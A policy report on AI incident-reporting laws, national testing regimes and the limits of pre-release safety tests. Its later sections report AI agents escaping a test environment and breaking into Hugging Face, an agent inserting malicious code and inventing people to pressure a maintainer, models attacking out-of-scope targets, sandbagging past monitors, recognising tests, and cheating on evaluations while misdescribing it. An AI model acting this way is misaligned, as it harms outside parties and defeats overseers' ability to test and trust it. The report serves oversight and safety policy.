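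India's rules have no such threshold. Unauthorised access to data must be reported whatever the damage. If the portal had belonged to an Indian agency and OpenAI had learned of the break-in at 9 a.m. on 1 August, OpenAI would have had to tell CERT-In by 3 p.m. But the portal was Australian, so OpenAI probably would not have had to report it to CERT-In.

None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell the portal's owner. Their reporting periods also all begin when somebody notices the incident, so the time between June and August, at least a month, would not have counted against the company. This gives developers that monitor their agents badly more time before they have to report. Australia now plans to require AI companies to notify its government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, which would at least settle who must be told.

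### What the rules leave out

#### Use inside the company

Article 73 covers only high-risk systems on the EU market. The definitions of an incident in California and New York extend to models that a company uses only internally. Both states also require large developers to submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer in California can choose a different "reasonable" schedule by telling the state in writing, while one in New York needs the office's agreement. The summary describes the company's own assessment, so officials can't tell from it what the company failed to look for.

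#### Near misses

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless the theft results in death, injury or a catastrophe. This is the worst gap in the American laws. The best time to warn other companies and the police is before the thief has used the model, and a report made after someone has been hurt does little to prevent harm. The EU code is better because it treats theft of the weights as a cybersecurity breach, which developers must report within five days.

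#### Events during testing

The two states exempt deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This is sensible, because otherwise a developer would have to report every successful test of whether its model lies. The exemption wouldn't cover an agent that used a hacking exercise to deceive its developer and attack a real company. Even then, the developer would have to report the attack only if it met one of the four definitions. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, but as far as is publicly known, they didn't injure anyone or cause damage on a catastrophic scale.

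#### Harm abroad

The EU's AI Act applies to providers wherever they are established, but Article 73 sends reports to the member state where the incident occurred, which leaves no recipient for a report about an incident in Sydney. RAISE applies based on where a company develops, deploys or operates the model, not where the harm occurs. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that SB 53 has no such express limit and may apply to developers outside California. A serious enough accident in Australia could therefore be reportable in both California and New York. SB 53 allows officials to pass the report to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which could perhaps include foreign governments.

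### Secrecy, lawsuits and the temptation to keep quiet

A first notice is less likely to show attackers how to repeat an attack than companies fear. California's form requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain-language description and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer can provide all of this without including the prompt that defeated its safeguards. The EU code requires more, including the chain of events and a root cause analysis, and a collection of such reports would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

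Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. They also restrict access to the summaries on internal use, which in California only staff with a specific need to know can see. These precautions are reasonable, though they leave customers and researchers with only an anonymised annual report. That report might not show whether five incidents involved one company's agents or those of five different companies. Officials could publish a fuller account once the developer has fixed the flaw, as security researchers commonly do with software.

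The fear of liability has a better basis. An exemption from public records requests doesn't stop a court from ordering a company to give its own copy of a report to someone suing it. New York's office must also consider passing reports to the attorney general, the official who can seek penalties under RAISE. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, argue that the governor softened this by letting companies qualify their liability when they report. The final wording in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) falls far short of immunity. It preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible, and it creates no new right for private citizens to sue.

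A developer that expects a lawsuit over hundreds of millions of dollars might therefore risk a $1 million fine and stay silent. But its employees could report it, which makes silence riskier. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who used it. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

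These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who overheard a discussion of the Medicare files would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 might not protect even a safety team member who made a disclosure about the files, because the company probably didn't violate the act by keeping quiet.

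Aviation offers a way to get more reports without abandoning penalties. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report near misses to NASA instead of the regulator that licenses them. NASA removes the names before it shares what it learns. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

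The same division would suit AI. A developer that promptly reports a stolen copy of its weights, or an agent that its monitors caught at the last moment, could avoid a fine for the mistake. If its agent has broken into someone else's computer, the developer should get no such protection and should have to tell the owner within days. New York could begin with the near misses, because RAISE lets the office add reporting requirements by regulation.

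## The UK, South Korea, Japan, Singapore, India and Australia

The Australian government learned of the Medicare break-in from a message OpenAI sent to a general e-mail inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, so other governments depend heavily on what those companies tell them. In early December 2026, South Korea was the only one of the six countries with a law in force that imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models.

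| Country | Who sets the requirement | Who tests | Is testing compulsory? | Who can stop a release under AI rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Ministries, as guidance | Developers | No | Nobody |
| Singapore | The media regulator, as guidance | Developers and private testers | No | Nobody |
| UK | Nobody, for frontier models | AI Security Institute, by agreement | No | Nobody |
| Australia | Nobody yet; law proposed | AI Safety Institute; independent evaluators proposed | No; proposed | Nobody; undecided in the proposal |
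| India | CERT-In, for its approved auditors | Approved auditors | Not for developers; law in preparation | Nobody; undecided in the planned law |
| South Korea | National Assembly and science ministry | Developers | Risk assessment is, above a threshold | The ministry can order a company to end a violation, but does not approve releases |

### Japan and Singapore: guides and tools

Under Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, but the Act contains no penalties. If AI harms people's rights, the government can look into the case and give the company guidance. Ministries publish more practical advice in their AI Guidelines for Business.

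The Japan AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in February 2024, writes guides to testing. One lists ten things to check, such as toxic output, privacy and robustness, and another explains how to plan and carry out red-teaming. The institute also offers a free evaluation tool. Each company decides for itself whether to use the guides or the tool, and what to do about a bad result.

In 2022 Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched AI Verify, a toolkit that combines software tests with a checklist based on 11 principles. A second toolkit, Project Moonshot, followed in 2024 with benchmarks and red-teaming for language models. Neither toolkit is a licence, and AI Verify sets no pass mark. In July 2026 IMDA added voluntary guidelines under which a chatbot gets an "info card" listing its limits, risks and safeguards, according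 to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026).

Singapore's binding rules apply to likely targets of AI-assisted attacks. The same month, the Cyber Security Agency announced a stricter code for owners of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and a new code for cloud services, both due later in 2026. Infrastructure owners will need the highest of five levels of a national security certificate, and their boards will have to review a plan for withstanding attacks at least once a year. The infrastructure code will also give technical guidance on simulated attacks and on searching networks for intruders. It can make Singapore's infrastructure harder to break into even if the government has little influence over AI laboratories in California, but it won't make any model safer.

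### The UK: expert testers without legal powers

The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has more than 100 technical specialists. As AI minister, Narayan told Parliament that the country could not rely only on developers to assess their own risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). But the institute needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model, and it can't block a release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the institute is not a regulator and that the UK has no legislation on frontier AI safety.

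Foreign governments can also cut off the institute's access to models. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from frontier models. By 12 October the institute had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Later that month the UK government promised it another £120 million, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in The Straits Times. The money will pay for more testers but doesn't give them a right to access models.

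The only bill close to becoming law is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about essential services and their suppliers. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI, and its supporters and critics disagree about how far it goes. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse. If an energy company used a model, for example, the developer could count as one of its critical suppliers. Miller describes a much weaker clause in *Cyber security*, one that lets the government gather information after someone loses control of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example of what it would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her with one.

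The government's account is closer to Miller's. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that later regulations will set the details. Those regulations could still be broad, so Smith's concern about scrutiny is reasonable. But neither writer describes a power to hold back a model before release. At the start of December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called the bill "upcoming".

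A House of Commons select committee has recommended a separate AI Safety and Security Bill for the next parliamentary session. The bill would create a regulator that could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The proposal is not a government bill.

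The regulator would be separate from the institute, which would supply technical evidence. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Separation would help because a developer may be more open with a tester that can't fine it. But the developer would know that the regulator could act on the tester's findings, so it would probably still be less open.

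### Australia: six proposed duties

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate for "frontier AI" companies that want to operate in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note, lists six duties. Companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
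- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The Australian AI Safety Institute, which has begun testing frontier systems, would provide technical expertise.

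The government made the announcement without publishing a draft law. It hasn't said whether computation, capability or revenue will define a frontier company, what evaluators may see, which incidents count, what "rapidly" means, or when the duties will start. None of the six duties expressly makes a release depend on the evaluation. If the final law is the same, a company could receive an alarming report from evaluators and still release its model, unless the duty to manage serious risks prevented it.

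A parliamentary committee has since recommended in its final report that evaluators have "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee also wants to bar regulators from penalising a company on the basis of what it must report about a possible incident, though they could still investigate independently. The government had earlier aimed to introduce legislation by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which relays ABC News. Passing it by then looks optimistic because so much is undecided.

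### India: audits now, perhaps a law later

The CERT-In guidelines of November 2026 run to 107 pages and sort AI systems into four tiers: low, moderate, high and critical. An auditor assigns the tier using eight factors, including the sensitivity of the system's data and the severity of a failure. A hospital's diagnostic tool would presumably rank well above a shop's chatbot. Mint reported that the guidelines also call for keeping usage logs for 180 days. ETSI's baseline sets no retention period.

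The guidelines bind only CERT-In's approved auditors, but an official told Mint that those auditors will use them to examine AI at large companies that need to pass a cybersecurity audit. A bank that needs such an audit would therefore have to take the guidelines seriously, though a developer that doesn't need one could ignore them.

In March 2024 India's IT ministry tried a stricter rule, telling large platforms to get explicit government permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement within about two weeks.

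In October 2026 India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the risks of AI had crossed a threshold and now required a law. Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* notes that as recently as December 2025, his ministry had said it wasn't planning one. Vaishnaw wants "some equivalent of stopping things if they go out of control", but didn't say who would stop them.

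There is little evidence that India plans to test models before launch. An NDTV Profit headline mentions such tests, but the article reports only that the government is weighing separate safety requirements for the most powerful models. NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute* adds that officials are considering testing standards and a safety institute. Mint's *AI governance* (2026) says the institute is already being set up.

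The ministry had not published its consultation paper on the law by late November. It was still vetting the paper internally, and other ministries have to see it before the public does. NDTV Profit's sources expected a 60-day public consultation and perhaps a bill in Parliament's Budget Session, which usually runs from late January to early April. Even if the ministry published the paper in mid-December, the consultation would last until mid-February. Officials told the Hindustan Times that they wanted to leave some rules to the regulators of individual industries, since a strict general rule "affects everyone".

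### South Korea: binding duties and small fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires developers of the largest systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

The threshold is 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's. Under the ministry's criteria, a system must also use the most advanced technology and pose a widespread and serious risk to life, safety or basic rights, so a developer above the threshold can still argue that the duties don't apply. In the EU, computation alone creates the presumption. According to Korean press reports when the Act took effect, no Korean model met the criteria. For now, the duties therefore matter mainly to foreign developers, whom the Act covers if their systems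 affect the Korean market or Korean users.

The Act also covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare, hiring and credit, where companies must manage risks, explain results as far as possible and provide human oversight. Companies should try to have these systems certified before sale, but certification is voluntary. Public bodies must give certified products priority when they buy high-impact AI, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to pay for certification.

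If a company breaks the safety rules, the ministry can investigate and order it to stop or correct the violation. Such an order could interrupt a service, but developers don't need the ministry's approval before a launch. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. Training a model with 10^26 operations costs roughly 7,000 times the maximum fine in computing time alone.

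The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, until 22 January 2027. During that period it plans to investigate only exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. A grace period is sensible for a start-up unsure how to label its chatbot's answers, but harder to defend for the few companies above the threshold, which already carry out similar assessments for the EU.

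According to Simmons & Simmons, the amendment introduced on 27 July 2026 would require model developers to mark AI output in machine-readable form, and companies that build products with those models to mark it so that users notice. As the firm describes it, the amendment doesn't change the safety threshold or the fines.

### What a smaller market can achieve

The cheapest option is to rely on tests done elsewhere. Developers usually sell much the same model around the world, so if the British institute finds a flaw and the developer fixes it, users in Japan benefit too. But a country that relies on others has no say in what they test or publish. CAISSI, which no longer publishes its research, offers other governments little to rely on.

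Joint testing gives a small institute more influence. The UK, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which government testing bodies formed in 2024 under another name. In a joint exercise published in 2025, members tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Japanese, Korean, Malay and Telugu. The models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. Japanese and Singaporean teams are well placed to find this weakness, which an American or British laboratory working alone could easily have missed.

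A country can also adopt an international standard instead of writing its own. Australia has made ISO/IEC 42001 a national standard, and Singapore has published tables that match AI Verify's checks to that standard and to NIST's risk framework. A company can then reuse much of its evidence, but the country takes on the standard's weaknesses, such as the lack of pass marks in ETSI's baseline.

Conditions on market access are the strongest tool, and the one Australia proposes to use, but they work only if a developer would rather comply than leave. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. She blames regulation, but the UK has no frontier AI law, so the delayed and withheld releases there must have other causes,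 perhaps including data protection rules. The higher EU figure suggests that stricter rules may lead developers to delay or withhold some releases, though not most.

Besides customers, Australia can offer AI companies land and renewable energy for data centres, and OpenAI is involved in building a large one outside Sydney. The parliamentary committee wants companies that train frontier models in Australia to give the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, early access to those models. Such a condition can apply before a model is released. Conditions on market access do not work well against open-weight models that Australians can download from foreign websites.

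### Mutual recognition and secret tests

Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's test results or certificates. One argument for it is that it saves time. Suppose six institutes each need two weeks with a new model. If they take turns, the developer waits twelve weeks. If they all test at once, the developer waits two weeks but has to support six teams and protect six points of access to an unreleased model. If instead they divide the work, with one institute testing hacking, another biology and a third the safeguards in Asian languages, each can use its scarce specialists where they are strongest.

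The Australian committee has similarly suggested that laboratories training their models abroad could meet Australia's requirements through the network of safety institutes, so evaluators in London or Washington might do the work. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham is offering the UK institute's expertise to other countries and wants an international agreement during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, ITPro reported. The governor of the Bank of England has called for more cooperation on testing new models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

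The Common Criteria arrangement is a precedent. More than 30 countries, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Australia, recognise certificates under it for the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. For most products, though, the arrangement covers only the lower levels of assurance, and governments rely on their own experts or closer allies for higher levels.

Critics of mutual recognition for AI object that governments can't share the most important tests, such as the NSA's classified hacking benchmarks. The WTO's treaty on technical barriers to trade encourages members to accept each other's test results, but lets them withhold information if they think disclosing it would harm their essential security. Even close allies can lose access to a model, as British testers did when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5.

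A government could share its conclusion about a model while keeping the test questions secret, but Australia might then learn only that the model had "acceptable" cyber risk, with no way to find out what the testers had tried or how much risk they had accepted. The testing country may also have an interest in the result, particularly if the developer is one of its largest companies.

Institutes that rely on the same test also share its mistakes. If one test has a 60% chance of finding a dangerous ability, it has a 40% chance of missing it. Three fully independent tests with the same odds would all miss it only 6.4% of the time (0.4^3). Real tests overlap, so the improvement would be smaller, but it is a good reason for at least two institutes to examine the most serious risks.

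Mutual recognition therefore suits audits of company procedures and tests of ordinary safeguards, where institutes can publish their methods and check each other's results. Close allies may be able to share details of national security tests, but Telecompaper reports that the UK's cyber bill would restrict international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That would include Australia but exclude Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India. Those four could still send the British institute their own test questions and ask for the scores. They would have to show the British their questions, but they would know exactly what the scores measured.

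## How much a passed security test shows

Even a government that has read every question in a test and trusts the testers must still decide what a good score means. Testers examine a model for a few days or weeks under conditions they choose, but the decision to release it covers years of use by people they don't know.

### No failures in a thousand trials

Suppose testers send a chatbot 1,000 dangerous requests, picked at random from those that real users make, and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1,000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so a chatbot that fails three times in a thousand would still get a perfect score in about one test out of twenty. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n* after *n* independent trials without a failure.

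If users send a million such requests a day, a failure rate of 0.3% means 3,000 dangerous answers a day. The true number could be much lower, but the test can't rule out 3,000. To lower that limit to one a day, the testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that users ask the kind of questions in the test. These assumptions are reasonable for accidents, such as a chatbot giving a parent the wrong dose of a medicine. But attackers keep changing a request until one version works, then reuse and share it. A "universal" jailbreak, which bypasses a model's safeguards on almost any subject, can raise the failure rate from nearly zero to nearly 100% for everyone who has it, although the model hasn't changed.

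OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of automated indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23%. By the calculation used for the retailer's e-mail agent, an attacker would still have about a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and about 88% in 1,000. For one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI sets a number of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it gives no harmful help in any of them, which better reflects how attackers work.

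Testers can also measure an attacker's effort in hours. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that red-teamers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for earlier models and several hours for later ones. They got past the safeguards of every system they tested. A gate that required total resistance would have blocked all of them, but a gate could reasonably require that a jailbreak take a minimum number of hours to find.

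### Models that behave differently in a test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted selling diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training data includes descriptions of them.

In September 2025, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train two OpenAI models not to take "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule, and then tested them in more than 180 simulated situations. The rate of covert actions by one of the models, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this belief made them behave better. The researchers therefore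 couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the test.

Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a similar caution to the model's system card, saying that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the company's monitors detecting it. OpenAI notes that these results come mainly from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer rules overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

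Cheating causes a different problem, because it can make a model look more capable than it is. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June to find its "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model exploited faults in the test or broke its rules more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

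| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

If a law had set a limit of 50 hours, whether the model passed would have depended on a scoring rule. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based that judgment partly on other test scores OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on its confidential information, although METR says the company's review changed none of them.

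AISI found similar behaviour in every model it checked for cheating. Rates in its hacking tests ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says that staff review the transcripts by hand before AISI publishes a capability result. Testers working to a launch date may not have time to do this.

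According to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehavior suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. But METR warns that if the next model shows much less misbehavior, it may be better behaved or it may have learned to hide, and an ordinary test before release can't show which.

### What the British institute found

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Agents had been doing a hacking exercise in a simulated network. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full abilities and left internet access on so that the agents could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

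Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The 10 runs don't reliably show how often this would happen elsewhere. Faulty instructions made the task look impossible in some runs, and nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way. AISI can't yet tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The other five models never did this in 44 runs, but even if those runs had been independent, the rule of three would give a 95% upper confidence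 limit of about 7% for their combined rate.

In September, AISI reported on GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release in a simulation with no live targets. Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally completed such an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit. Part of the increase may reflect skill, since a less capable model could attempt the same attack and fail. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have detected the simulation and behaved differently because of it.

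OpenAI had run its own test of whether models stay within an authorised target. Astra went beyond the target 0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 48% of the time, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket. Both organisations' figures can be correct, because they tested the model in different situations. But a regulator that saw only OpenAI's test would have seen a perfect score for Astra.

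A test that finds a dangerous ability is stronger evidence than a test that doesn't. On 1 December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's results imply a true success rate of at least about 78% under those conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but it might have done better with a larger budget or a human helper.

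The test conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists disabled safeguards, no security team watching the network, and a configuration error that gave the models more access than AISI had intended. AISI found and published that error. An error in the classified American benchmarks would be harder to catch, because the National Security Agency both sets the standard and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using independent, federally funded research centres with the necessary clearances as assessors, but Executive Order 14409 doesn't require this.

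### The test environment needs a standard too

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 began as a safety test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier warnings.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents use an internal software store to exchange messages, and some get onto the internet |
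| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the store |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The store fails under the agents' activity, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents use another unknown flaw to reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
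| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and links it to the breach |

Three weeks passed between the alert of 27 June and the discovery. Outsiders have not fully examined the decision to continue, because OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to review only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

Biologists study dangerous germs in laboratories whose containment level rises with the danger. A similar standard for AI tests could require a closed network, separate passwords for each agent, live monitoring, and someone on duty who must stop the test after an alert. It could also require testers to check that each task is solvable, because impossible tasks preceded some of the misbehaviour at both OpenAI and AISI.

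Both organisations have since tightened their own rules. AISI's testers must now justify internet access, and the institute is adding live monitoring. ETSI's baseline requires companies to separate their development environments, but it wasn't designed for agents that try to break out. None of the laws described earlier sets a containment level for these tests. A standard that required a sealed network would make the tests less realistic, and a model may recognise them more easily as tests.

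### What a pass no longer covers

Even a sound result applies only to the model, tools and safeguards that the testers examined. The table lists the main gaps and how far the rules close them.

| Gap | Proposed remedy | Rules in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time before release | Begin testing during development | Signatories of the EU code must do this; the voluntary American review lasts at most 30 days |
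| Updates after the test | Test again, or state in advance which changes the result covers | The EU code requires updated reports; ETSI only recommends retesting |
| New tools | Analyse the risks again before adding them | ETSI requires a new threat analysis, but its standard is voluntary |
| Removed safeguards | Test with and without them | The EU code requires testers to draw out a model's full abilities; CAISI tests this way by agreement |
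| Open weights | Before release, test versions retrained to be dangerous | Article 55 covers the largest open models but doesn't name this test; the American review exempts open models |
| Use inside the company | Test before internal use | No government approval anywhere; the draft SAFE AI Act would require testing |

Independent evaluators used to have about five weeks with a model before launch and now sometimes have five days, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's successful runs of Zero Energy took a median of 42.6 hours each. Testers can run many copies at once, but they also have to read the transcripts, and they can't spend five months building a new test after the model arrives. AISI published its Zero Energy results two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale, although OpenAI says the institute had tested a pre-release version (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın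 yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*).

METR wrote its assessment of GPT-5 to cover small improvements to the model as well. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked whether it counted as a small improvement. A regulator could sensibly accept such a check for minor updates and require a full test for larger ones, much as the AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification of a high-risk system.

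A new product can change the risk even when the model stays the same. On 29 September, 26 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a section to the model's system card on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works unattended all day has more chances to do damage than a chatbot that answers one question at a time, so the earlier test results don't automatically apply to it.

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. AISI found that filtering dangerous material out of the training data of open biological models was effective, but that later fine-tuning could undo the effect. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger one as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking by retraining it, and judged that the retrained model was still below the company's "High" risk level. Any developer of open models could run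 the same test before release. The need for such tests is growing because open models are catching up with closed ones in hacking. AISI found in July 2026 that the leading open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

Internal use is the largest gap. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a gate at the point of sale would not have stopped it. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them, and then restricts their use for a period. These tests are a real gate, but OpenAI sets the pass mark and can change it. METR argues that outsiders need deep access to a developer's internal systems to check whether its models are learning to evade monitoring.

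### Why imperfect tests are still worth running

Semafor reports that few people expect anyone to be able to truly certify an AI model as "safe". Testing can still be useful if it finds enough problems, early enough, to justify its cost.

In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another attack, the flaws let an intruder take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. CAISI had seen the product before release but found the flaws afterward, so the case supports continued testing more than it supports a deployment gate.

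In May 2025, before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5, the British institute, AISI, began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, which led to technical fixes and stricter filters. Anthropic has said that it redesigned part of its safeguards because government testers found a universal jailbreak.

Tests can also delay a release. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that its latest evaluations meant it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It strengthened its protections before releasing the model in September. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, OpenAI later suspended the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of unauthorised behaviour similar to what AISI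 had seen in its simulation.

These examples come mostly from developers and institutes that want testing to look worthwhile, and nobody publishes a matching list of dangers that the tests missed. A pass may also do harm if officials or customers treat it as a guarantee and relax other protections. But the tests are cheap to run. At the median cost of $168 per run, twelve runs of Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000, though building the network cost far more.

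A deployment gate can avoid much of the false reassurance of a passed test by treating passes and failures differently. If testers show that a model can break into well-defended networks, there is good reason to hold it back until its safeguards have withstood a serious attack. Not finding that ability justifies release only with the tools and safeguards that the testers examined, and only until the developer changes those tools or safeguards or someone finds a better way to test.
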